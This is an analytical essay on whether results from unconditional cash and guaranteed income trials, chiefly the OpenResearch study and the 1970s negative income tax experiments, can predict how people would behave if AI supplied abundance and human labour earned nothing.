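# Whether Evidence from Cash Support Programmes Applies to Abundance Provided by AI

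## What the studies measured and what the AI question asks

An unconditional cash transfer is money that a government, charity or research group gives people without requiring them to work, look for work or spend it in a particular way. When the money comes regularly and goes to a chosen group, typically people on low incomes, it is usually called a guaranteed income. A universal basic income goes to everyone in a country or community, including the rich. Researchers have tested these kinds of payments since the late 1960s, nearly always to find out whether recipients stop working. Karl Widerquist, a political philosopher at Georgetown University in Qatar, concludes in *Further Reflections on Basic Income Experiments* (2021) that most people worked in almost every trial, and that any fall in work was small enough for the scheme to remain affordable.

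Cash trials are already part of the public debate about AI. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) drew on evidence from OpenResearch, which paid people 1,000 dollars a month for three years, when it summarised the case for basic income as an answer to automation. People can also use the trials to predict what would happen if AI one day supplied everything people need and helped with anything they tried to do. An optimist can argue that people who received cash kept working, so people with unlimited help would keep busy too. A pessimist can point to the small drop in working hours that researchers recorded in some of the same trials and expect a far bigger gift to cause a far bigger drop. Both arguments use measurements from one kind of society to make a claim about another.

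### The society in question

The other society, called the target setting from here on, is one where AI supplies goods and help, and human labour earns nothing because machines do every job better and more cheaply. Nobody has lived in such a society. The closest official description is probably the most severe of three scenarios in the *Economic Policy Framework* from Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude. In that scenario, unemployment passes every historical peak while the economy produces record output, resulting in a "structural decoupling of productive contribution from income". Anthropic still proposes public spending on care and community jobs, so that paid work remains for those who want it. The target setting has no such jobs, or none that require a human.

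In 2026, several heads of AI companies proposed ways to share the wealth of a society like this. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that if AI permanently drives down the demand for labour, a significant fraction of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He named universal basic income as one form of it, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. In April Elon Musk called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government", as The Washington Times (2026) reported, and he was still predicting universal high incomes in October, according to Puri (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare*. Musk's new name adds little, because an unconditional income for everyone is a basic income however large it is, as Widerquist (2026) points out in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong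 About Universal Basic Income*.

*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) describes a May interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough, and favoured "universal basic compute" or public wealth funds. The compute idea goes back to 2024, when Altman, on a podcast that TechSpot quoted, imagined everyone getting a share of a future model's computing power: "they can use it, they can resell it, they can donate it".

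A share of computing power is hard to compare with a cash payment because the recipient can either sell it or use it. A recipient who sells it gets money at that month's market price and is then in much the same position as a participant in a cash trial. One who keeps it has an AI assistant that can write letters, plan a business or do homework, which no cash trial has given its participants.

None of these proposals is a worked-out plan. Anthropic lists basic income as a candidate it is not yet ready to advocate, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The proposals also deal mainly with how people would eat and pay rent. Amodei treats the need for meaning, purpose and agency as a separate problem, which he calls "ultimately more important" and thinks policy cannot directly address. The argument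 about passivity concerns agency, which is a person's ability and readiness to set aims and act on them.

### What a randomised trial measures

In the better cash studies, researchers recruit a group of people and choose by lottery who gets the money, a method called random assignment. This makes recipients and non-recipients alike on average at the start, in age and schooling and also in traits researchers didn't ask about, such as ambition. If recipients later work 33 hours a week and non-recipients work 34, and the gap is too large to be chance, the money caused the difference.

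The income effect is the change in how much people work when they have more money but the reward for work stays the same. A flat monthly payment isolates this effect fairly well, because recipients need their wages less but still earn the same amount for each hour of work. Many of the older North American trials instead used a negative income tax, a guaranteed income that shrinks as earnings rise. If the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a worker who earns ten dollars more keeps only five. The drop in hours in such a trial therefore combines the effects of having more money and of gaining less from work. In both designs, the reward for work stays above zero.

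Random assignment makes the comparison within a trial valid, but it does not establish whether the result would hold for other people, in another place or decade, or under other rules. Better randomisation cannot answer this question of external validity, which depends on how the trial's setting differs from the new one. Six differences between the cash studies and abundance provided by AI matter most.

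| | Typical cash trial | Target setting |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the help | A supplement to earnings, at most a modest living | All the goods a person needs, and help with every task |
| Duration | Two to five years, seldom longer | A lifetime, and the next generation's |
| Share of the population | A sample, occasionally a whole village or town | Everyone |
| Reward for work | Wages continue | None |
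| Form of the help | Money | The finished task |
| Withdrawal | Payments end on a known date; jobs are still there | The provider could stop; there are no jobs to return to |

The size of the payments is the most obvious of these differences and the easiest to underrate. A project in Stockton, California, paid 500 dollars a month, and newspapers reported that recipients had found more work. Widerquist remarks that such a sum never gave people much opportunity to leave the labour market. A study with payments that small can't show how people would behave if they could afford to stop working.

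The form of the help gets less attention but may matter more in the end. People who receive cash mostly still have to do the work themselves. A mother who spends her payment on a nursing course, for example, still has to pass it. Unlike a cash payment, an AI that completes a task takes over the part where the person's own effort made a difference, which changes what they can gain by trying.

A person whose payments end in 2027 has good reason to keep up skills and contacts, and this alone could explain much of the steady work in the trials. Under abundance provided by AI, that reason disappears because no employer is waiting. But losing support becomes riskier, because someone who has forgotten how to manage without it has no wage to fall back on.

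### Carrying a result from one setting to another

Statisticians have a standard way to adjust a trial result for a population with a different make-up. Split the sample into groups that respond differently, measure the effect in each, and weight the effects by the groups' shares in the new population:

effect in the target = sum over all groups of (the group's share in the target × the effect measured in that group)

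Take an invented trial. The payment lowers employment by 2 percentage points among people who live where jobs are plentiful, and by 8 points among people who live where jobs are scarce. Four fifths of the sample live among plentiful jobs. The trial average is

0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−8) = −3.2 points.

Now a government wants to bring in the same payment in a depressed region where the shares are the other way round. The forecast there is

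0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−8) = −6.8 points,

more than twice the headline figure, although no individual in the calculation behaves any differently. Two assumptions hold the forecast up. People in scarce-job areas must respond in the new region as they did in the trial, and the supply of jobs must be the only thing that both changes the response and differs between the two places.

According to Widerquist, the researchers who ran the negative income tax trials of the 1970s deliberately sampled the people most likely to change their working hours. They left out people already outside the labour force, who would have been expensive to pay, and people earning far too much to receive anything. Journalists and politicians then read the drop in hours as a forecast for the whole country, but the national effect would probably have been a small fraction of it.

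The rule cannot estimate the effect for a group that was absent from the trial. In a hypothetical society halfway to the target setting, 10 per cent of people might face plentiful jobs, 40 per cent scarce ones, and half might have no prospect of paid work. The first two groups contribute 0.1 × (−2) + 0.4 × (−8) = −3.4 points. The remaining half contribute 0.5 times an effect that nobody has measured. In the target setting itself, nobody has any prospect of paid work, so none of the trial's results enter the calculation.

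The measured effect on employment went from −2 to −8 as jobs grew scarce, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether it would keep getting worse as jobs vanish, which is the question in dispute. Where nobody has a paid job, a payment cannot lower employment, so the effect on employment would be zero whether or not the payment made people passive. Researchers would have to measure something else, such as how people spend the day, whether they learn things, and whether they finish what they start. Some cash trials did record how people spent their time, though most of the headlines were about hours of paid work.

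### Danaher's argument

The philosopher John Danaher put the general worry into numbered premises on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *Basic Income Experiments and the Case for the UBI* (2017). Danaher likes the idea of a basic income, which makes the scepticism more interesting. He uses the term "ecological validity" for roughly what this section has called external validity. The argument goes:

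1. If basic income experiments are to be good evidence of what a universal basic income would do, the world of the experiment must be sufficiently similar to the world with the basic income.
2. The experimental worlds are too dissimilar.
3. So the experiments are not good evidence of what a universal basic income would do.

Danaher treats the first premise as relatively uncontroversial and concentrates on the second. He imagines a world in which every adult gets the income, whether or not they are able or willing to work. The income is enough to live on, which he puts at 30 to 50 per cent of national income per head, or just under 18,000 dollars a year in the United States on 2016 figures. Domestic taxes pay for it, so some people lose money. In this world, work has also become harder for most people to get and less important to their self-worth.

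He finds that each trial falls short on several counts. A village scheme in Namibia covered nearly everybody but paid only about 2 per cent of national income per head, and one in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh paid 6.5 per cent of regional income per head. The charity GiveDirectly gave Kenyan families far larger sums relative to local incomes, but only to selected households and for a limited time. Foreign or outside donors paid for all three. The North American trials were more generous than the village schemes, but they were open only to families below an income ceiling, and some lost a large share of their participants.

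Danaher thinks the most important gap is that everyone who has ever received an experimental basic income was still "massively incentivised to work". It makes sense for them to put the extra money into a course or a van, because the investment will pay off. A trial can't show what people would do with the money if work were no longer an option for most of them.

This objection is stronger against the target setting than against basic income. Someone defending an ordinary basic income for today's economy, where work remains available, could drop the fourth feature from Danaher's list, but that feature is most of what defines the target setting. His point about taxpayers, however, is somewhat weaker there. If machines produce the wealth and their owners pay the tax, the scheme would reduce few people's wages, so few would have that reason to work less.

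The argument is weakest at its first premise. "Sufficiently similar" sounds like a single test that a trial passes or fails, and the conclusion follows only if a trial that fails provides no evidence at all. Danaher does not quite believe that, since he allows that the trials are good evidence for the narrower claim that unconditional income can greatly benefit selected poor groups.

### What a small trial leaves out

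Kate McFarland, a former reporter for the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), had similar doubts, but unlike most sceptics she hoped a basic income would loosen the hold of paid work on people's lives. She feared that trials would miss this effect if it occurred. She lists five limitations. Trials are short, and they cover only part of the population. They cannot ethically leave anyone worse off, so they include no one who pays in more than they receive. The trials then under way in rich countries enrolled only people who were poor, unemployed or on benefits, and nearly all the participants were adults who had grown up with the idea that one must earn a living.

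McFarland argues that a trial's short length and partial coverage together limit how many people stop working. Few people will give up a career for two or three years of payments, since the gap might keep them from getting another job. If a few did so under a permanent scheme for everyone, friends and colleagues would see them managing, some would follow, and working part-time or not at all might come to seem normal. Her one piece of evidence that choices spread this way comes from a 1970s Canadian trial that offered a guaranteed income to the whole town of Dauphin, Manitoba. More teenagers finished high school, and Evelyn Forget, who analysed the records, described survey answers in which teenagers had stayed on partly because their friends could afford to stay on too. McFarland therefore sees the larger question as "What would you do if everyone's income were taken care of?"

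All of this suggests that there would be more change in the target setting than in any trial, but not what kind of change. McFarland acknowledges that the ripple is speculation, and that the first people to quit might provoke anger about "parasitism" instead of imitation. If trial participants keep working as before, she can attribute that to the trial's design, so no result from this type of trial could count against her hope. A pessimist who expects AI to make everyone idle could dismiss the same result in the same way.

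The point about upbringing seems to me-free reading the one that bears hardest on AI.

Of the five points, the one about upbringing probably matters most for the AI question. Every adult in a cash trial learned to read, hold a job and put up with boredom in a world that required it. Children raised with abundance provided by AI would not grow up under that requirement, so no study of adults can show how they would develop.

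Widerquist (2018), in *The Devil's in the Caveats*, compares the question of basic income to a jigsaw puzzle strewn across the floor of a large, dark, locked room, and an experiment to a light shone through one window. Researchers can map the pieces near the window, make out others dimly, and see nothing in the corners. The effect on employers is one of the things they cannot see. If many people with bad jobs could afford to refuse them, firms would have to raise pay or improve conditions, and some people would then return. A trial with a few thousand participants in a labour market of millions is too small to cause this. The setting of AI-provided abundance is simpler than the present in this respect, because it has no employers left to respond.

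Widerquist adds that how people put the evidence together depends on their moral values. Two people can agree that a payment cut work by an hour a week and disagree about whether that is harmful. Where human labour earns nothing, the economy loses nothing from that hour, and anyone who still calls the reduction harmful needs a reason that concerns the person working less.

### Mechanisms that both settings share

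A reader can accept nearly all of this and still reject Danaher's conclusion. Engineers can learn about a bridge by stretching a steel cable in a laboratory, even though the laboratory looks nothing like a bridge, because steel fails for the same reasons in both places. A cash trial might likewise teach us something about abundance provided by AI, if the same cause is at work in both settings and nothing in the AI setting cancels its effect.

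Relief from money worries is one effect of cash support that could plausibly carry over to abundance provided by AI. The political scientist Bru Laín, whom Widerquist discusses, calls such benefits "redundant effects" because if lack of money causes stress and debt, giving people money will predictably reduce them. People who are poor now should therefore get the same relief from AI-provided abundance, but people who already have enough should expect much less.

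The income effect, in which people work less because they have more money, may also be relevant. Some pessimists hold that people exert themselves only because they need the money. If that were true, even a partial payment should reduce effort, so the small responses in the trials are some evidence against the claim. That evidence is limited because recipients of 500 dollars a month still needed most of their wages.

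How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it was under one view than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the optimist gave a 95 per cent chance that most recipients would keep working, and the pessimist, who knows that recipients can still earn wages during a trial, gave it 90 per cent. If most do keep working, an observer who began at 50 per cent confidence in the optimist's view should move to about 51 per cent. The finding is solid but does little to settle the dispute. Cash trials provide no evidence about help that finishes the task, because neither side makes a prediction about such help that giving people money could test.

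## The OpenResearch study: 1,000 dollars a month for three years

The non-profit group OpenResearch organised a cash trial that paid each person more than any other recent American trial with published employment results. A thousand low-income adults in Texas and Illinois received 1,000 dollars a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and another 2,000 received 50 dollars a month for comparison. Household income before the trial averaged about 29,900 dollars a year, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported the trial's effects on work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) and revised their estimates in September 2025.

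Most participants joined after receiving a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes below three times the federal poverty line. The organisers left out households on disability benefits and people in subsidised housing, who might have lost that support by accepting the money. About 58 per cent of participants had a job at the start, and 57 per cent lived with children.

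The 50 dollars gave the comparison group a reason to stay in touch, and 96 per cent of all participants took part in the final interview. The researchers also sent monthly online surveys, collected time diaries through a phone app, and obtained the wage records that employers file with each state. Everyone knew when the money would stop, because the organisers sent five reminders during the last year.

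### What recipients did

Excluding the payments, recipients' income fell by about 1,800 dollars a year relative to the comparison group. The share in paid work fell by 3.9 percentage points, and average working time fell by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar paid, the household's other income fell by around 29 cents.

Much of the press coverage dates from July 2024, when the team released the first version as an *NBER Working Paper*, so it reports smaller numbers.

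| Effect of the larger payment | July 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's other income, per year | −1,500 dollars | −1,800 dollars |
| Participation in the labour market | −2.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Participant's working hours, per week | −1.3 to −1.4 | −1 to −2 |

The revised participation figure combines surveys with employers' records, and the two disagree. Employment fell by 2.2 points in the surveys and by 6.6 in the employers' records. The employers' records omit freelance and gig work, but the surveys showed no sign that recipients had moved into it. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that the surveys may understate the fall. Recipients came to value work more and to think worse of people who don't work, so some may have been reluctant to admit that they had no job.

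The figures for the average fall of an hour and a half of work a week fit a small share of recipients being without jobs better than they fit all thousand recipients working slightly less. A job of 40 hours a week for 50 weeks is 2,000 hours a year. If 3.9 per cent of recipients lack such a job when they would otherwise have had one, average hours fall by 0.039 × 2,000 = 78 a year, or 1.5 a week. That could account for the whole drop even if no other recipients changed their hours.

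The employment gap between recipients and the control group widened as the trial went on, then seemed to narrow near the end, when recipients were looking for work more. After the payments stopped, the gap was smaller still and no longer statistically significant. This supports the suspicion that a known end date keeps people working or looking for work. Trials that vary the length of the guarantee, as some of the negative income tax experiments did, test this more directly.

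Recipients in Texas cut back on work more than those in Illinois. Employment was growing faster in Texas, and a worker who expects to find another job easily risks less by leaving one. In the invented example above, by contrast, people responded most where jobs were scarce. The state comparison is only weak evidence that job prospects matter, since Texas also had lower living costs and thinner public benefits, and the team had not planned the comparison in advance.

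The diaries show that participants spent the freed time mainly on leisure, with small increases in time spent travelling and managing money. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on child care, exercise or self-improvement. One explanation from 2024, given in United for Impact's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs publishes findings*, was that single parents had cut back on work to look after their children. The diaries don't support this, and in the revised analysis earnings fell more among people without children.

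Vivalt and colleagues found no overall improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, on measures ranging from promotion prospects to cancelled shifts, and could rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Advocates of cash had hoped that the money would let people hold out for better jobs, and recipients did stay out of work longer, by 0.8 months on top of an average of 7.8. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but few more of them started one. Formal education did not rise overall, though participants in their twenties may have pursued slightly more of it.

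The team had also asked economists to predict the results, and 43 of them answered the questions on employment. Their predictions of the fall in work were roughly right, if a little low, but they were too optimistic about what recipients would do instead. They expected enrolment in further education to rise by between 2.5 and 4.4 points, and the estimate for the final year was 0.2. The economists were therefore less accurate on the question that matters for a society without jobs, which is what people do when they stop working.

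Life satisfaction and other measures of well-being rose in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group. Stress and food insecurity fell at first and then also returned to that level. OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024) reports that the researchers aren't sure why, though some recipients had bought cars that later broke down. Relief from money worries did not last in this trial, which weakens the case for expecting it to carry over to abundance provided by AI. But recipients still had bills they could fail to pay, and under real abundance they would not.

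### Why small trials and large ones disagree

Other American trials often found that cash raised employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counted 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. Only 30 assigned the money at random and published results on employment. On average, those 30 raised employment by 0.8 percentage points. But the four trials with at least 500 recipients (Los Angeles, Chelsea, Compton and OpenResearch) lowered it by an average of 3.2 points.

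A reader can therefore find support for different conclusions about whether cash discourages work. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, a review for the Jain Family Institute, found that, averaged across studies, it did not do so appreciably. This is possible in theory, since cash can pay for the car or the child care that makes a job possible. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, use models of job search to show that a basic income could raise or lower employment.

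Much of the scatter among the small trials is luck. Several of them had about 110 recipients and 132 people in the comparison group, and in the average trial 53 per cent of participants had a job at the start. If the money did nothing, the employment rates of two such groups would still differ by chance, with a standard error of roughly

√(0.53 × 0.47 × (1/110 + 1/132)) ≈ 0.064,

or 6.4 points. The usual 95 per cent margin is about twice that, 13 points in either direction. If a payment truly lowers employment by 3 points, a trial of this size will nonetheless show a rise about one time in three. Estimates in the review run from −18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to +20 in Denver, and it's hard to believe that similar payments had such different effects. For groups as large as OpenResearch's, the same formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points.

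But luck raises some results and lowers others, so its effects should cancel out over many trials. The 26 smaller trials average +1.4 points, 4.6 points higher than the four largest, and chance alone would not usually produce a gap that wide.

Missing participants may explain part of it. In the trials where dropout could be calculated, an average of 37 per cent of participants were missing from the data by the end. If recipients who lose their jobs stop answering surveys while non-recipients in the same position keep answering, the payment will appear to have raised employment. Almost all the small trials relied on surveys alone, and OpenResearch's surveys showed a smaller fall than the employers' records did. Some trials counted unpaid care at home as employment, although Corinth and Mayhew tried to remove it.

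The largest trial, in Los Angeles, had 3,202 recipients but lost 55 per cent of its original sample, so size does not guarantee quality either. Weighting all 30 trials by their number of recipients gives an average of about −0.4 points, close to zero. The OpenResearch trial itself is the better reason to believe in a modest fall, because it kept nearly all its participants and their answers could be checked against records they had not filled in.

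Reports from 2026 do little to change this. Mureithi (2026), in *Can political leadership help move guaranteed income from temporary pilots*, described an Atlanta pilot that gave 300 residents 500 dollars a month and left employment unchanged, and argued that this challenges the belief that money discourages work. Even with a comparison group of equal size, such a pilot has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a fall in employment as large as the one OpenResearch found. In Brookline, Massachusetts, 53 public housing residents received 750 dollars a month for a year, along with coaching. Everyone who had been behind on rent caught up, according to Mureithi (2026), in *Dozens of Brookline public housing residents got $750 a month*, but the published results cover household finances, not work.

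Google helped pay for pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that gave people about 1,300 dollars a month for a year. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), the reporter Eli Tan described one recipient, Ms Weeks, who supported her toddler, her mother and her sister while attending community college. She was clearly not passive that year, but hers is a single case, and we can't tell how the year would have gone without the money.

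### From 40 per cent more income to ten times as much

Someone who wants a forecast for a much larger gift might start from the elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in income. It averaged −0.18 in the four largest trials, so a 10 per cent rise in income went with a 1.8 per cent fall in employment. Now suppose that AI makes a household ten times as rich, an increase of 900 per cent. Extending the trials in a straight line gives

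−0.18 × 900 per cent = −162 per cent,

which is impossible, because employment cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. The alternative is to hold the elasticity constant over proportional steps, so that every doubling of income removes the same fraction of the employment that remains, about 12 per cent. Employment is then multiplied by

10^(−0.18) ≈ 0.66,

a fall of 34 per cent. Both calculations start from the same measurement.

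| Rise in income | Straight line | Constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent (OpenResearch) | −7.2 per cent | −5.9 per cent |
| 87 per cent (the largest rise in the 30 trials) | −15.7 per cent | −10.7 per cent |
| 900 per cent (ten times the income) | −162 per cent | −34 per cent |

At the start, 58 per cent of people were employed, so the first row implies a fall of 4.2 percentage points on one reading and 3.4 on the other. The measured fall was 3.9 points with a standard error of 1.7, so even the best of the trials isn't precise enough to distinguish the two readings. Comparing trials doesn't help either. The payments raised household income by between 18 and 87 per cent, but Corinth and Mayhew found no tendency for employment to fall more where income rose more.

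Neither formula describes the possibility that people would keep working until support is enough to live on, and then stop in large numbers. None of these trials paid enough to test this. Lottery prizes reach much higher sums, but lottery winners, like the people in these trials, live in an economy where they can choose to keep or leave a job.

### What the study has to do with AI

Sam Altman started the study with automation in mind. He had argued in 2016 that technology might make a basic income necessary and that someone should first test the idea on a small scale. Altman and OpenAI's non-profit arm gave OpenResearch a combined 24 million dollars, according to Jarow's 2024 Vox article, *Artificial intelligence isn’t a good argument for basic income*. The papers published in July 2024 did not mention AI, but headlines about them did, such as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman-Funded Study Finds UBI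 Won’t Save Us From AI*.

That headline goes beyond the evidence, since the trial took place in an economy that was adding jobs. In *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* (2024), Jesús Gerena, who runs UpTogether, one of the organisations behind the Brookline pilot, objected instead that the media had treated the results as confirmation of negative stereotypes.

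Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, went through the paper and was disappointed by the results. He thought recipients had been given roughly an extra year's income and had ended up about where they began. He counted the lost working hours against the payments, because today's jobs mostly produce something and society loses that output when people work less. But he concluded that we can learn little from a study like this one about a world where AI leaves people unable to work gainfully, since having them work would then be a burden rather than a benefit.

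This seems right about the economics. Corinth and Mayhew, whose figures support critics of basic income more than its advocates, are equally cautious. They doubt that the results would generalise to a world where AI had already transformed the labour market, even if the pandemic had not disrupted the trials.

Jarow supports basic income but wants to separate it from AI. If campaigners present it as the answer to mass unemployment and the unemployment never arrives, Jarow argues, support will collapse, even though cash would still reduce poverty. Jarow also doubts that payments this size could replace wages. A family of four in the United States needs about 104,000 dollars a year to live on, but would receive 48,000 if each member, including the children, got 1,000 dollars a month. These arguments concern politics and budgets, and someone could accept both and still think we can learn something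 about human motivation from the trial.

*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, published in Reason in April 2026, uses the research to argue against a universal income. It argues that such an income would be dangerous because people will need time to move from the jobs AI destroys to new ones. The longer spells out of work in the OpenResearch trial lend this some support. But the argument assumes there will be new jobs to find, so it does not address a future in which human labour earns nothing.

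### Whether more leisure means less agency

A pessimist about AI could still point to the diaries, which show that people used the money partly to do less. The pessimist could argue that if a modest payment has that effect, unlimited help will leave people doing very little.

Vivalt and colleagues describe working less as a choice that shows how highly recipients value time away from work. Jarow calculates from the 2024 figures that recipients gave up about 125 dollars a month in exchange for five and a half extra hours. He adds that Americans of all political persuasions once saw growing leisure as the promise of capitalism. A parent who turns down a Saturday shift to take the children swimming has exercised agency. Counting every lost hour of paid work as lost agency assumes that people should have the same aims as their employers.

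OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* (2024), the group's own summary, goes further and says that recipients had more agency. Its examples are moving to a new neighbourhood and taking an interest in new businesses. Moving is fairly good evidence, because recipients were 4.1 percentage points more likely to move home during the trial than the comparison group, of whom 43 per cent moved. Interest in a business is weaker evidence because so few people acted on it.

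Less encouragingly, recipients' periods without work grew longer, and the share who reported a disability rose by 4.3 percentage points. This rise was no longer significant by the final survey, and may have occurred because recipients saw doctors more often and received diagnoses. Neither finding is evidence that recipients had stopped making plans.

A few people could still have done so without it showing in the averages. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the study, told Jarow that when one person works much more and another works less, "it all kind of averages out". In one of the nine interviews OpenResearch published, a man who had lost his job in the pandemic said the money let him "explore what I really wanted out of life". The interviews were voluntary, so people with good stories may have been more willing to take part.

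The diaries are poor evidence on this question. They separate social leisure from solitary leisure, and neither rose by a statistically significant amount on its own. Learning the guitar and half-watching television could both be recorded as time alone. When people can earn wages, choosing to forgo them is some evidence that they wanted the free time for something. If human labour earned nothing, people would have free time whether they wanted it or not, so having it would no longer be evidence that they wanted it.

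## The negative income tax experiments and the length of the guarantee

Recipients in the OpenResearch trial knew when their payments would stop, and people who expected support for life might have cut back on work much more. Between 1968 and 1980, the American and Canadian governments ran five experiments with a negative income tax, which Widerquist (2024) describes in *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s*. The largest offers some evidence on how the length of the guarantee affects work, because its organisers promised some families three years of support, others five and a few twenty.

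### How a negative income tax works

The guarantee in a negative income tax is the amount a family receives if it earns nothing. The withdrawal rate is the share of each dollar earned that the family loses from its payment:

payment = guarantee − withdrawal rate × earnings,

until the payment reaches zero. With a guarantee of 12,000 dollars a year and a withdrawal rate of 50 per cent, a family that earns 10,000 dollars receives 12,000 − 0.5 × 10,000 = 7,000, and has 17,000 to live on. The payment runs out when earnings reach 24,000.

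A second family also earns 10,000 dollars but receives a flat payment of 7,000, so both families have the same income. If the second family stops working, it loses 10,000 dollars, whereas the first loses only 5,000 because its payment rises to 12,000. Economists call the response to this lower reward for work the substitution effect. Because of it, a negative income tax should reduce work more than a flat payment that leaves people equally well off.

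The effect of a guarantee on work also depends on the welfare rules people faced before it. Under the official rules at the time, welfare recipients could lose nearly a dollar in benefits for every dollar they earned, so a negative income tax raised the reward for work for some of them. In a companion paper on single parents, the economists Chris and Craig Riddell found that those who had been on welfare beforehand worked more under the guarantee in Denver and Manitoba.

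### Why the length of the guarantee should matter

Suppose a worker has 30 working years left, receives 5,000 dollars a year, and spreads the money evenly over those years. Ignoring interest, the gift is worth this much:

| Length of the guarantee | Total paid | Value per remaining working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 15,000 dollars | 500 dollars |
| 5 years | 25,000 dollars | 833 dollars |
| 20 years | 100,000 dollars | 3,333 dollars |
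| 30 years | 150,000 dollars | 5,000 dollars |

For someone who plans over a lifetime, a three-year trial provides a tenth of the money that a lifelong guarantee would, so the income effect should be correspondingly small. People who live from month to month and can't borrow will respond more to this year's money, so the length of the guarantee should matter less to them.

A short trial can also miss part of the response because people are slow to change. Widerquist notes that hours fell mainly because recipients who were out of work took longer to find their next job. A worker with a steady job could not respond this way until the job ended, which might not happen during a three-year trial.

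The withdrawal rate can push the result the other way. Harold Watts, one of the economists behind the New Jersey experiment, compares a three-year trial to a sale on laundry soap in Levine, Watts and colleagues' *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments*. Shoppers stock up while soap is cheap, and workers may take more time off while time off costs them only half as much income as usual. Under a permanent scheme they would have no reason to hurry. A flat payment doesn't change how much income people lose by taking time off, so the OpenResearch trial has no such bias to offset the effect of its short length.

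### Three years against five in Seattle and Denver

The Seattle-Denver experiment enrolled about 4,800 families with low to middle incomes and gave roughly half of them a guarantee. Gary Burtless, who surveyed the American experiments for the conference volume *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* (Munnell, 1986), reports that the average Seattle-Denver plan guaranteed about 115 per cent of the poverty line and had a withdrawal rate of about 50 per cent. Most recipients had three years of support, and about a quarter had five.

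The original analysts, Philip Robins and a co-author named West, found that hours of work fell much further in the five-year group.

| | Three-year guarantee, in its second year | Five-year guarantee, when the fall was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands | −7 per cent | −13 per cent |
| Wives | −14 per cent | −27 per cent |
| Single mothers | −13 per cent | −32 per cent |

These columns reflect both the length of the guarantee and the time families had to adjust, which was also longer for the five-year families. Robins and West estimated that husbands took 2.4 years to show 90 per cent of their full response, wives 3.6 years and single mothers 4.5. When they compared the groups at the same point in time, husbands and wives with the longer guarantee still worked less, but single mothers did not. The larger fall for single mothers therefore seems to come from having more time to adjust, with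 no sign that they were anticipating longer support.

In *Are There Treatment Duration Differences in the Seattle and Denver Income Maintenance Experiments?*, Stephens (2007) re-examined the gap for couples. About 60 per cent of households had also taken part in a job-training experiment, and the original analysts had made strong assumptions about its effects to get more precise estimates. When Stephens relaxed those assumptions, the difference between men with three years of support and men with five shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The difference for women almost disappeared.

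Stephens adds that the original findings had conflicted with the standard life-cycle model, in which people plan work and spending over their whole lives, and that the new ones mostly agree with it. This agreement offers an optimist limited reassurance, because someone who plans this way could respond almost identically to three-year and five-year guarantees and very differently to a lifelong one. In the example above, moving from three years to five adds 333 dollars to the yearly value of the gift, while moving from three years to a lifetime adds 4,500.

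### The families promised twenty years

The twenty-year group should be more informative. Midway through the experiment, the organisers told about 150 Denver families that their guarantee would last twenty years. The government cancelled the guarantee in 1980. Widerquist says a few people had a guaranteed income for about nine years and, for part of that time, believed it would last twenty.

In *The labor supply response of twenty-year families in the Denver income maintenance experiment*, Robins (1984) studied how much families worked when they were guaranteed payments for twenty years. Robins found few significant differences between these families and the others in the experiment, according to Price and Song (2025), *Online Appendix for "The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance"*.

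With so few families, even a large difference could go unnoticed. In Denver about 84 per cent of husbands had jobs at the start, and the guarantee lowered the figure by about 5 points. Suppose that the twenty-year promise really doubled the fall to 10 points, that all 150 families included a husband, and that researchers compared them with 1,000 husbands on shorter guarantees. The standard error of the difference would be roughly

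√(0.79 × 0.21 × (1/150 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 points, for a margin of about 7 points either way. A single survey of this size would miss the 5-point difference about seven times in ten. Repeated surveys would help somewhat, but Burtless thought the group was probably too small to yield useful results.

Nearly all the twenty-year families had started in the comparison group, and the organisers switched them after the original random assignment, so their selection was also not cleanly random. They therefore had less time to adjust than families who had a guarantee from the beginning. Some may also have doubted that the government would keep paying into the 1990s, and it did not. Robins's result makes it unlikely that people would leave work en masse within the first few years, but it cannot show that twenty years of support has the same effect as three.

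### New estimates from the old records

The experiments have other faults that limit confidence in the measured fall in work, whatever the length of the guarantee. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, reanalysed the data on two-parent families. They found that in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle, families with and without the guarantee already differed before the payments began.

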